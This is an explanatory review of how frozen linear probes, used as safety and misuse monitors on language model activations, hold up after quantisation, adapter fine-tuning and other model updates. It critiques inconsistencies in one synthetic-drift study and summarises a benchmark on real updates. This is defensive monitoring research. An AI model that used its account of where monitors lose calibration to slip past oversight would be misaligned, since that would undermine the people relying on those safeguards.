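# How Well Classifiers Built on Model Embeddings Survive Real Model Updates

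## What is tested when a classifier stays fixed and its model changes

A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers before it produces any output. These vectors are called *embeddings* or *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that estimates some property of the text from one of these vectors, such as whether a request is harmful or a comment is toxic. Engineers train the probe on labelled examples and then run it alongside the model.

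Probes are already part of real safety systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose first stage is a linear probe. Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. Probes are attractive because they add very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

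Developers compress, fine-tune and replace models, and each such *model update* changes the vector that a given text produces. A *frozen probe* is one that its owners keep unchanged after the update, so it receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Results from published tests of frozen probes differ. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a little artificial noise to embeddings makes a toxicity probe no better than guessing. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that fine-tuning a real model often degrades probes but compressing it rarely does.

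### From a text to a flag

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token. The length of this vector, called the model's width, is 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two open models common in this research. The probe's builder picks one layer and uses its vectors. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the network. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tried every second layer and kept the one whose probe did best on held-out prompts from the old model.

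A text of fifty tokens has fifty vectors at that layer, but a simple probe takes one as input. Reducing them to one is called *pooling*, and studies do it differently. Duan uses the final token's vector. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the last eight tokens' vectors, and Shire and Kim average over the whole prompt in part of their study.

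Next comes *standardisation*. From each coordinate the builder subtracts its mean over the training texts, then divides by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values run large. Call the result z(x) for a text x. Logistic regression then finds a vector of weights w and an offset b, which give each text a score:

s(x) = w·z(x) + b

The dot product w·z(x) multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. A fixed function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score s into a probability. Training picks w and b to make this probability close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones, with a penalty on large weights to limit how much the probe fits chance patterns in the training set. The *mean-difference probe* is simpler and needs no such fitting. It scores a text by how far its activation lies along the *class direction*,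 the direction from the mean embedding of one class to the mean embedding of the other.

The classifier also needs a threshold. The default is a score of zero, where the probability is one half, but a deployer worried about false alarms will usually want a higher one. Shire and Kim set their threshold, T, using benign prompts held out from the training data. T is the lowest observed score that at most 1% of those prompts reach. With 1,000 benign prompts, T is near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on which few prompts happen to score highest. To average out this variation, they redrew the split 1,000 times.

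Freezing a probe means keeping all of this: the layer, the pooling rule, the means and standard deviations, w, b and T.

### Changes in the input and changes in the model

A probe can meet unfamiliar numbers for two quite different reasons. In an *input shift* the model stays the same and the texts change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise badly to very long ones, and they also tested conversations of several turns. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, study toxic language that changes as users adopt coded terms and adapt to enforcement. A *natural shift* is the opposite case: the texts stay the same and a real model update changes their embeddings. To measure it, an evaluator runs identical texts through both models. (*Synthetic drift*, such as the noise of Sahoo and colleagues, is an attempt to imitate a natural shift by altering stored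 embeddings, with no second model involved.)

The dataset and the model can change at the same time. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, handle this by testing a change of dataset within one model and, separately, a change of both dataset and model. A change to the template that a chat model wraps around each user message is easier to miss, and a new release may alter the template along with the weights. Shire and Kim had three such cases, including the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds a default block of system text. They could not separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the new weights.

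Model updates themselves range from a change in number format to an entirely different network. From lightest to heaviest:

1. **Quantisation** stores the model's weights in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, to save memory. In its common form it involves no further training.
2. **Adapter fine-tuning** trains a small set of added weights on new data and leaves the original weights alone. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Developers can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model, and QLoRA trains one on top of a quantised model.
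3. **Post-training** turns a base model, which merely continues text, into a chat or reasoning model. It can include training on example answers, training on human preferences, reinforcement learning, and distillation, where the examples come from a stronger model.
4. **Further pretraining** continues the original training on general text. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) has an example, with probes trained at one checkpoint of the open model OLMo-3-32B and tested at a later one.
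5. **Retraining from a new seed** repeats the training from different random starting weights.
6. **A new architecture** changes the design of the network, often including its width and its number of layers.

This ranks updates by how much of the model's training the developer redoes, which is a poor guide to how much the activations change. Tsatsos compared the activations of post-trained models with those of their base models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Reinforcement-learning checkpoints scored 0.9998 or higher, while distilled models scored 0.79 to 0.96.

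The break is sharper between the fourth kind of update and the fifth. In the kinds up to further pretraining, the new model is derived from the old model's weights, so coordinate 17 of the new activation develops from coordinate 17 of the old one. A fresh random start removes that link. Bakker and Louizos point out that even models of equal width can use different coordinates internally, and if the widths differ, the product w·z(x) cannot be computed. A probe then needs a translation between the models before it can be used. One option is *realignment*, a map that carries new activations into the old coordinates (or the reverse), fitted on *anchor texts*, a fixed set of unlabelled texts run through both models.

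### The score identity

For a linear probe, the effect of an update comes down to one added term. Take a text x and let z_old(x) and z_new(x) be its activations in the old and the updated model, both standardised with the old model's means and standard deviations. Let Δ(x) = z_new(x) − z_old(x) be how far the update moved that text. Then

s_new(x) = w·z_new(x) + b = w·(z_old(x) + Δ(x)) + b = s_old(x) + w·Δ(x)

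The new score equals the old score plus w·Δ(x). This is exact for an update of any size if the probe is linear and the two vectors have the same length. Sahoo and colleagues use the same equation with random noise in place of Δ(x).

An activation has thousands of coordinates, but the probe's output depends on a single combination of them, set by its weight vector w. Tsatsos notes that movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. An update that shifts activations slightly along w can therefore ruin a probe that a much larger perpendicular shift would leave intact.

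It helps to split the added term in two. Let m be the average of w·Δ(x) over the texts and r(x) what is left for each text, so that w·Δ(x) = m + r(x). Now compare a harmful text p with a benign text n:

s_new(p) − s_new(n) = s_old(p) − s_old(n) + r(p) − r(n)

The common part m cancels, so it cannot change which of the two scores higher. It does shift every score relative to the fixed threshold, which has the same effect as moving T by the same amount in the opposite direction. Only r(x) can change the ranking, and this pair swaps places only if r(n) − r(p) exceeds the old gap between their scores.

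Five invented scores make this concrete. Texts A and B are harmful, C, D and E are benign, and the threshold is 0.

| Text | Old score | After a common shift of +2.0 | Uneven shift | After the uneven shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 2.0 | 4.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| B (harmful) | 0.8 | 2.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| C (benign) | −0.4 | 1.6 | +0.9 | 0.5 |
| D (benign) | −1.2 | 0.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| E (benign) | −2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

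On the old model, the probe flags only A and B. The common shift keeps the texts in the same order but lifts C and D over the threshold, so two of the three benign texts become false alarms. Raising the threshold to 2.0 restores the original results. The uneven shift averages zero over the five texts, but it moves B below both C and D. The probe now misses B and flags C, and no threshold can fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to catch B also flags C and D.

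Some uneven shifts don't harm the ranking. If r(x) is positive for harmful texts and negative for benign ones, the classes move apart and the probe improves. If r(x) grows in proportion to a score's distance from the average, the scores spread out and keep their order, but more benign texts may then cross a high threshold.

Shire and Kim measured how much of this occurs in practice. When Mistral-7B v0.1 changed from its base version to its chat version, the false-positive rate at a threshold set for 1% false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC, a measure of ranking, fell by just 0.0058. Between two releases of the Mistral chat model, the frozen probe instead began to miss more harmful prompts. The share it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUC. The false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of their 18 main tests, but the AUC never fell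 far enough to meet Duan's proposed criteria for a degraded probe. Eight of the 11 come from a first group of updates that Shire and Kim did not choose by a rule fixed in advance, so the proportion is weak evidence about updates in general. Still, it seems well established that a threshold can fail even when the probe ranks prompts about as well as before.

An estimate based on the mean and spread of the benign scores matched the actual change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, against 73.0% for an estimate based only on the shift in the mean. Many of those cases had hardly changed. Among the 22 that had, the first estimate matched in 17 and the second in 9, so changes in the spread matter as well as shifts in the mean. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change but doesn't forecast it.

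### Measuring what the probe has lost

*AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For a small sample, we can compute AUC by counting pairs. The table above has six pairs of one harmful and one benign text. The harmful text scores higher in all six pairs on the old model and after the common shift, so the AUC is 1.0 both times. After the uneven shift, it scores higher in four, so the AUC is 0.67.

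AUC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which nobody would use. *Recall at a fixed false-positive rate* focuses on the useful ones. It is the share of positives that the probe catches when the threshold lets through 1%, or 5%, of negatives as false alarms. Duan records both measures. After an update, the evaluator finds the threshold again on the new scores, so a shift common to all scores changes neither this recall nor AUC. The rates at the old, frozen threshold are a separate measurement, which Shire and Kim call the *operating point*. These are the rates a deployer will get if they change nothing.

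Two further measures use a probe's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses. *Expected calibration error* sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A bin with average confidence 0.90 in which 70% of predictions are correct has a gap of 0.20. A *high-confidence error* is a wrong prediction made with confidence above some cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues use 0.8, which corresponds to a score above about 1.39 or below about −1.39. Text C in the table becomes a high-confidence error under the common shift, because it is benign but its new score of 1.6 corresponds to a 0.83 probability of being harmful. Both measures can therefore get worse while AUC stays at 1.0. A rate of high-confidence errors needs a stated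 denominator, because these errors can be a far larger share of all errors than of all texts.

Comparing AUCs has a difficulty of its own, which is that the scale is compressed near the top. Tsatsos converts AUC into *class separation*, written d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes in units of their spread. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the two means lie d′σ apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score then has mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

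AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For an AUC of 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and d′ is about 1.81. Equal falls in AUC can hide very unequal losses. Going from 0.99 to 0.95 costs about 0.96 units of separation, while going from 0.75 to 0.71 costs about 0.17. Real scores are never exactly bell-shaped with equal spreads, so d′ is best treated as a change of scale.

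There is also the matter of what to compare the frozen probe with. Its own AUC on the old model is the obvious choice, but an update may make the two classes easier or harder to tell apart for any probe at all. The better reference for what is achievable is a *retrained probe*, trained afresh on the updated model's activations. *Retention* puts the two together:

retention = (AUC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUC of the retrained probe − 0.5)

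Bakker and Louizos report transfers between models as retention, which is the transferred probe's AUC above chance divided by the retrained probe's. If the transferred probe reaches 0.80 and the retrained one reaches 0.90, retention is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Tsatsos computes the same ratio in d′, which gives about 66% for these AUCs, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. Retention also means very little when the retrained probe is barely above chance. If the transferred probe reaches 0.53 and the retrained one 0.55, retention is 60%, even though neither probe is accurate enough to deploy.

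## Artificial drift added to embeddings

Synthetic drift means disturbing stored embeddings to imitate a model update. It takes little compute, and the evaluator can set the exact size of the disturbance, which is impossible with a real update. The results apply to real updates only if the disturbance resembles one. Sahoo and colleagues tested a toxicity probe this way and concluded that developers must retrain such classifiers every time they update the model. They report that the probe's performance collapsed, but much of that collapse does not follow from the drift formulas they give.

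### The experiment

The texts come from Civil Comments, a public collection of about 1.8 million news-site comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. Sahoo and colleagues split the ratings at 0.5 into toxic and non-toxic and drew a balanced sample of 10,000 comments, with 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They ran the comments through two Qwen models. They describe Qwen-0.6B as a base model with pretraining only. Qwen-4B-Instruct has also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

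Each comment's embedding is the vector at its last token, scaled to length 1. The probe is a logistic regression on the standardised coordinates of these unit vectors. Its AUC on undisturbed test embeddings is between 0.85 and 0.90.

The artificial drift takes three forms. Here z₀ is the original embedding, d is its number of coordinates, and σ is the size of the drift. Normalize(·) divides a vector by its length, so every drifted embedding again has length 1.

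*Gaussian drift* adds independent noise to every coordinate, and Sahoo and colleagues intend it to stand for training noise or quantisation error:

z = Normalize(z₀ + ε), where each coordinate of ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

*Directional drift* pushes all embeddings the same way, as a stand-in for fine-tuning:

z = Normalize(z₀ + σv)

Here v is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then kept for all texts and all values of σ. *Subspace drift* mixes each embedding with a rotated copy of itself, to imitate a change of architecture:

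z = Normalize(Rz₀), where R = cos θ · I + sin θ · Q and θ = σ · 90°

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

The drift starts at σ = 0 and rises in equal steps to 0.10 or 0.15 over six or eight "checkpoints". A separate sweep goes up to 0.25 in steps of 0.01. Every checkpoint after the first is the same set of test embeddings with more drift, not a saved version of a model, which is what the term normally means.

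### The reported collapse

At σ = 0.028 the AUC is 0.4975, which is chance, and it stays between 0.50 and 0.52 as σ rises to 0.10. According to Sahoo and colleagues, drift below 0.01 lowers AUC by less than 5%, while drift above 0.02 makes the probe nearly random. The three forms of drift produce similar AUCs at the largest σ, roughly 0.46 to 0.52, though subspace drift does slightly more damage than Gaussian drift.

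The probe's accuracy drops to 51.7%, but its mean confidence falls much less, from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the wrong predictions, 72% have confidence above 0.8. Expected calibration error rises from 1.2% to 22.6%, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right just 56% of the time. Sahoo and colleagues call the confident errors silent failures because an operator who watches only average confidence would notice little wrong.

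Some of these numbers fit together. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, here 0.73 − 0.517 = 0.21, and 22.6% is just above that. Others don't fit:

- Confident errors supposedly make up 38.4% of all test texts. With 48.3% of predictions wrong, that would be 80% of the errors, not 72%.
- The calibration plots show the error growing from 6.1% to 26.9%, not from 1.2% to 22.6%.
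- The result at σ = 0.028 belongs to "checkpoint 1", but the stated schedules put that checkpoint at 0.014, 0.020, 0.021 or 0.030.

The reported figures probably come from several runs with different settings, though the parameter list gives only one random seed, 42. These mismatches would matter little if the formulas predicted the collapse.

### How far the noise moves an embedding

In their abstract, Sahoo and colleagues equate σ = 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°. This is correct for directional drift, because a step of length 0.02 at right angles to a vector of length 1 rotates it by arctan(0.02), or 1.1°.

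Gaussian drift is another matter, because σ is then the size of the noise in each coordinate, and there are 896 of them. The squared length of the noise is a sum of 896 squares that average 0.0004 each, which comes to 0.36. Its length is therefore about

σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The noise has 60% of the embedding's length. A random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given embedding, so adding the noise turns the embedding by arctan(0.60), or about 31°. Elsewhere, Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as 2% of the embedding's length.

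The same σ thus means very different things in the three formulas:

| σ | Gaussian drift (896 coordinates) | Directional drift | Subspace drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.10 | 72° | 5.7° | 9.0° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

The angles for subspace drift are approximate because R is not exactly a rotation. It stretches some vectors slightly, and the renormalisation removes the stretch.

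At σ = 0.15, Gaussian drift rotates the embedding most of the way to a right angle, where nothing of the original would be left. We would expect a probe to fail after that much rotation. The claim that it fails after a rotation of only 1° is surprising, but that figure doesn't apply to Gaussian drift.

Standardisation enlarges the noise again. The squares of a unit vector's 896 coordinates add up to 1, so their average is 1/896, and the typical coordinate has a standard deviation across texts of at most √(1/896) = 0.033. Noise of 0.02 is therefore at least 0.6 standard deviations. It can be more, because embeddings of different texts often share a large component that adds to their length but not to their variation. If two random texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.9, only a tenth of the squared length varies between texts. The typical standard deviation then falls to about 0.011,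 and the same noise is 1.9 standard deviations in a typical coordinate.

Sahoo and colleagues note in their appendix that they add the drift before rescaling to unit length, which "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms", and that real updates may have different characteristics. The first open question they list is how large the drift in production updates is. But in their conclusions they write that classifiers can fail catastrophically "under realistic model updates" and that the threshold of 1% to 2% probably understates the danger. The experiment can't support either statement, because they never measured a real update. Quantisation error, which Gaussian drift is partly meant to imitate, rarely did much harm to the probes that Duan tested on real models.

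### Whether the formulas produce a collapse

Sahoo and colleagues explain the cliff with a signal-to-noise ratio. The score of a drifted text is its old score plus w·ε, the same identity that holds for any update of a linear probe. For Gaussian noise the added term has variance ‖w‖²σ², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. They assume a typical score of about 1 and a weight length of about √d, which gives

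signal-to-noise ratio ≈ 1/(dσ²) = 1/(896 × 0.0004) ≈ 2.79

The paper then compares this ratio with a "reliability threshold" of about 3, below which classification supposedly falls to chance. It gives no source for the threshold, and another part of the appendix puts the noise variance at 0.5 and the ratio near 1.

A classifier can still work well at a ratio of 2.79. The noise variance is 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. A text's score of 1 falls below zero only if the noise lowers it by more than 1.67 standard deviations, which happens about 5% of the time.

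If the two class means are +1 and −1 and AUC starts at 0.90, each class has a variance of 1.22. The noise raises that variance to 1.58 and lowers AUC to 0.87. With the larger noise variance of 0.5, AUC falls to 0.86. For AUC to fall to 0.55, the noise variance would have to be about 125, some 350 times the figure in the appendix.

Part of the account could hold if the calculation included standardisation, which it omits even though the probe's weights apply to standardised coordinates. If the weights had a length of √896, about 30, the noise in the score would have a standard deviation of 15 or more, and AUC at σ = 0.02 would fall to about 0.55. With a weight length of 5, it would fall to about 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on the length of the weights, which Sahoo and colleagues don't report. The training objective they print would keep that length below 0.83, because it adds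 the squared length, multiplied by λ = 1, to an average loss that is only 0.69 when all weights are zero, so the minimum total can't exceed 0.69. But they also call λ = 1 the default of scikit-learn, the software library they used, and for 7,000 training texts that default amounts to a penalty about 14,000 times weaker, which would permit much longer weights.

Even long weights can't produce the cliff. Doubling σ doubles the standard deviation of the noise and quadruples its variance, whatever the weights are. Suppose, with Sahoo and colleagues, that AUC starts at 0.90 and has lost no more than five points at σ = 0.01. That caps the noise variance at σ = 0.01, and so at every other σ:

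| σ | Lowest AUC consistent with 0.85 at σ = 0.01 | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.77 | about 0.50 |
| 0.028 | 0.71 | 0.4975 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.46–0.52 |

These values assume bell-shaped scores. Renormalisation changes them little, because it shrinks signal and noise by almost the same factor. Gaussian noise produces a smooth decline, but the reported curve drops far too fast between 0.01 and 0.028 to match it. The sweep moved in steps of 0.01, so it included no drift values between zero and 0.01, and the claim that small drift is harmless can rest only on the result at 0.01. If that result was poor, the probe failed as soon as any drift was added, and the curve had neither a safe region nor a sudden drop after it.

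The other two formulas make the problem worse. Directional drift adds the same vector σv to every embedding, so it shifts all scores equally and doesn't change AUC.

Only renormalisation could change the ranking, because it divides the embeddings of different texts by slightly different lengths. But a unit vector's component along a random direction is typically about 0.033, so these lengths differ by less than 0.1% at σ = 0.02 and by about 0.5% at σ = 0.15. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 should therefore stay close to 0.90, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that it falls to chance.

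Subspace drift can change the ranking because it changes the score by different amounts for different texts, but the rotation is small. If we again assume a weight length of 30, which makes the collapse easier to produce, and coordinates that all vary equally, AUC would be about 0.85 at σ = 0.028 and 0.62 at σ = 0.15. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that subspace drift was the most harmful of the three.

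At σ = 0.02, the three formulas give similar results even though they turn an embedding by 31°, 1.1° and 1.8°. A common cause outside the formulas seems a more natural explanation than the one Sahoo and colleagues give, a "fundamental fragility" that doesn't depend on the kind of disturbance. For example, if the drifted embeddings had fallen out of order with their labels, AUC would be 0.5 for every kind of drift. That is a guess, and it would not explain a good result at σ = 0.01. The paper names a code repository, where one could check that labels stay matched to texts, that v is the same for all texts, and that drifted embeddings are standardised in the same way as the originals. Until someone reruns the code, the collapse is best treated as an unexplained result rather than a measured property of probes.

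### Confidence when the ranking has gone

The claim about confident errors is sounder in principle. Confidence depends only on the score's distance from zero, so noise that moves a score from +2 to −2 makes the prediction wrong but leaves the confidence at 0.88. Sahoo and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Because the calculation doesn't measure whether the embedding has changed, average confidence is a poor way to detect drift, and this conclusion doesn't depend on their experiment.

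The paper's reported numbers still don't match its explanation. Adding independent noise spreads the scores out, which raises mean confidence. For a well-calibrated probe with an AUC of 0.90 and bell-shaped scores, the class means are about 3.3 apart. At σ = 0.028, renormalisation shrinks that gap to 2.5. The scores would then need a standard deviation of about 14 to bring AUC down even to 0.55, and mean confidence would be around 0.96. At σ = 0.15, much less of the original signal survives, so less noise is needed to reach the same AUC, but mean confidence would still be about 0.87. Both figures are above the probe's initial 0.85, whereas the reported mean is 0.73. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can't explain the difference, because at this spread it would raise confidence further.

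Noise of this kind should raise average confidence, so a deployer shouldn't expect a modest dip in confidence when the classifier fails. Other changes could lower average confidence without harming the ranking, such as an update that pulls all scores towards zero but keeps their order.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the probe after each update, but they never trained one on drifted embeddings, so we can't tell from their results whether drift removed information or only changed how it is encoded. Subspace drift applies the same map to every text, so a retrained probe could learn to undo it. Gaussian noise differs from text to text, and retraining can't recover the information it hides. A real update is more like subspace drift in this respect, since the new model applies one fixed computation to every text.

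### Are aligned models harder to safeguard?

Sahoo and colleagues make a further claim, that instruction-tuned models are about 20% worse than base models at keeping toxic and non-toxic text apart. If this were right, the training that makes a model behave better would also make it harder to monitor. They compared their two models on the training embeddings and under the largest drift:

| Measure | Qwen-0.6B ("base") | Qwen-4B-Instruct |
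|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.245 | 0.198 |
| Fisher ratio | 4.23 | 3.12 |
| Texts nearer to the wrong class mean | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Fall in AUC at the largest drift | 39.2% | 41.2% |
| Silent failure rate at the largest drift | 35.2% | 42.1% |

The *silhouette score* compares each text's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the other class. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. The *Fisher ratio* is the squared distance between the two class means, divided by the sum of the two classes' average variances per coordinate.

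The comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment, because the two models also differ nearly sevenfold in size. A fair test would compare one model before and after instruction tuning. The Qwen3 family includes such pairs, so the choice is strange. The smaller model also may not have been a base model. FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Highlights*, a copy of the model's description, lists Qwen3-0.6B as both pretrained and post-trained. The version with only pretraining is called Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The appendix of Sahoo and colleagues refers to Qwen3-0.6B. If they loaded the model of that name, both of their models were post-trained.

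The stated embedding widths add to the doubt about which models the experiment used. The paper gives 896 coordinates for Qwen3-0.6B and 1,024 for Qwen3-4B, but Qwen's published configuration for Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560. In Qwen's table of its related text-embedding models, the 0.6B version has at most 1,024 coordinates and the 4B version 2,560. A width of 896 belongs to an older model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. The widths may just be errors in the write-up, or the experiment may have used two small models, neither of them Qwen3-4B. A larger width would make the Gaussian noise even stronger. With 2,560 coordinates, σ = 0.02 turns an embedding by 45°.

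The separation measures also have problems. The Fisher ratio sums the distance between class means over all coordinates but averages the variance, so it tends to grow with the width of the model, and ratios from models of different widths aren't comparable. Correcting for this would make the instruction-tuned model look worse. The Fisher ratio and the silhouette score also disagree. At a width of 896, a Fisher ratio of 4.23 means that the squared distance between the class means is about 1% of the total variance within a class. If the classes have similar shapes, texts are nearly as far from their own class as from the other, so the silhouette score should be close to zero, but the reported score is 0.245.

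The difference in lost AUC under drift is too small to mean anything. If both probes start at 0.85, they end at 0.517 and 0.500. An AUC near chance, measured on 2,000 texts, has a standard error of about 0.013, so a gap of 0.017 could easily be luck. Each model was run only once, so we can't tell how much the result varies between runs. The gap in silent failures, 35.2% against 42.1%, is larger, but it comes from the same unexplained collapse. The appendix defines the silent failure rate as the share of errors made with high confidence. If that share is 72% overall, these two rates can't be using the same definition. They look like shares of all texts.

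Sahoo and colleagues suggest that RLHF moves borderline texts to intermediate positions, which would shrink the margin between the classes, and that instruction tuning uses part of the embedding for other tasks. They tested neither idea, and some evidence suggests the opposite effect on class separation. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that safety training measurably separates harmful from benign content in a model's activations, and that some modifications that remove safety training collapse this separation. The study covers 14 model configurations from four families, but its estimates are noisy and its detector classified only 10 of the 14 correctly. Harmful content also differs from toxicity in news comments, and alignment training could plausibly make one easier to distinguish and the other harder.

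## Quantisation and adapter fine-tuning

Sahoo and colleagues added noise to embeddings to imitate quantisation and fine-tuning. Duan quantised and fine-tuned real models, then ran frozen probes on the modified models. Quantisation lowered the typical probe's AUC by less than 0.01. Fine-tuning with small adapters lowered it by about 0.04 to 0.06, and over 40% of the probes lost at least 0.05.

### What each update does to the weights

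Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, 256 in an 8-bit format and 16 in a 4-bit format. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) summarises the methods, which differ mainly in how they limit the resulting error. LLM.int8() handles activation coordinates with unusually large values separately. NF4 is a 4-bit format designed for normally distributed weights. GPTQ uses approximate second-order information, and AWQ uses activation statistics to find the most important weight channels. SmoothQuant rounds activations as well as weights, and its 8-bit version is called W8A8.

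LoRA adds two thin matrices, B and A, whose product changes an existing weight matrix W to W + BA. At rank 16, the setting Duan used, the adapter for a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has 114,688 numbers, compared with 12.8 million in W. The low rank restricts the directions in which the matrix can change, but not how far it can change.

A runtime adapter computes the contribution of the low-rank update BA separately for each input, while merging adds BA to the weights W once. Both methods give the same model apart from rounding. QLoRA stores W in the 4-bit NF4 format during training, so the updated model contains both rounding error from quantisation and a learned change.

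### The benchmark

Duan used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained probes for four properties:

- **Harmfulness**: whether a prompt from the WildGuardMix dataset has a harmful label.
- **Personal information**: whether a text contains concrete personal data.
- **High-stakes**: whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation. These prompts are synthetic, built from matched high- and low-stakes templates on the same topics.
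- **Refusal-compliance**: whether a prompt from the XSTest dataset is really unsafe or only sounds unsafe. Despite the name, the label describes the prompt, and it stays the same whether or not the model refuses.

Each property has up to 1,000 examples, of which 70% are for training. XSTest has only 450.

The twelve updates are five kinds of quantisation (INT8, NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8), three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained for general instruction following, safe refusal, and rewriting text to remove personal information, and the QLoRA adapter only for safety. Duan read the activations at six layers and trained five probes per setting, each on a different 85% of the training examples.

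A *cell* is one frozen probe tested after one update. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, and Duan completed 2,520. The other 360 would have tested Gemma under GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8, but there were no public versions of Gemma quantised with these methods.

Duan set three criteria before the full run. A *large drop* is a loss of at least 0.05 AUC, and a *failure* is an AUC below 0.70 after the update. Probes count only if their AUC was at least 0.75 before the update. All 2,520 met this condition, so every failure is also a large drop.

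### Large drops by type of update

| Update | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | −0.0021 | 7 of 480 cells (1.5%) | none |
| GPTQ and AWQ | −0.0059 | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | none |
| W8A8 | −0.0062 | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | none |
| LoRA | −0.0374 | 312 of 720 (43.3%) | 99 (13.75%) |
| Merged LoRA | −0.0381 | 311 of 720 (43.2%) | 99 (13.75%) |
| QLoRA | −0.0571 | 129 of 240 (53.8%) | 33 (13.75%) |

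In total, quantisation produced 16 large drops in 840 cells and fine-tuning produced 752 in 1,680. The cells aren't independent, since many share a model, an update and a test set, but the gap is large enough to be clear even with wide error bars. It appears in both models and doesn't depend on the 0.05 cutoff. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, quantisation produces large drops in fewer than 7% of cells and each kind of fine-tuning in more than 35%. Quantisation also has little effect at any of the six layers, while fine-tuning does damage at most of them.

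Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but the QLoRA row covers one adapter trained on safety data, while the LoRA row pools three adapters, including one trained on general instructions. A fair comparison would set the QLoRA safety adapter against the LoRA safety adapter alone, but Duan doesn't report a separate figure for the LoRA safety adapter.

Quantisation rounds every weight in a model but changes little, and Duan suggests this is because quantisation methods aim to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning aims to change it. Some direct measurements fit this. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, computed the class direction between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after simulated quantisation. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 (an angle of about 15°) at 4 bits. Sampling noise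 explains part of the 4-bit difference, because even two halves of the same prompts, both run through the 4-bit model, gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.980. Varshney concludes that the direction did rotate at 4 bits, since 0.9647 is well below that average. Bhandari and Wade measured directions that encode sentiment and length of reasoning in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4.

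A 15° rotation does little harm to a probe. If the distance between the class means and the spread of the scores stay the same, a mean-difference probe that keeps the old direction retains cos 15°, or about 97%, of the separation. An AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.944, which is close to the median losses Duan measured.

The good results for quantisation do not rule out a shift common to all scores. Such a shift would not affect AUC or Duan's recall figures, and Varshney points out that some quantisation methods introduce constant offsets.

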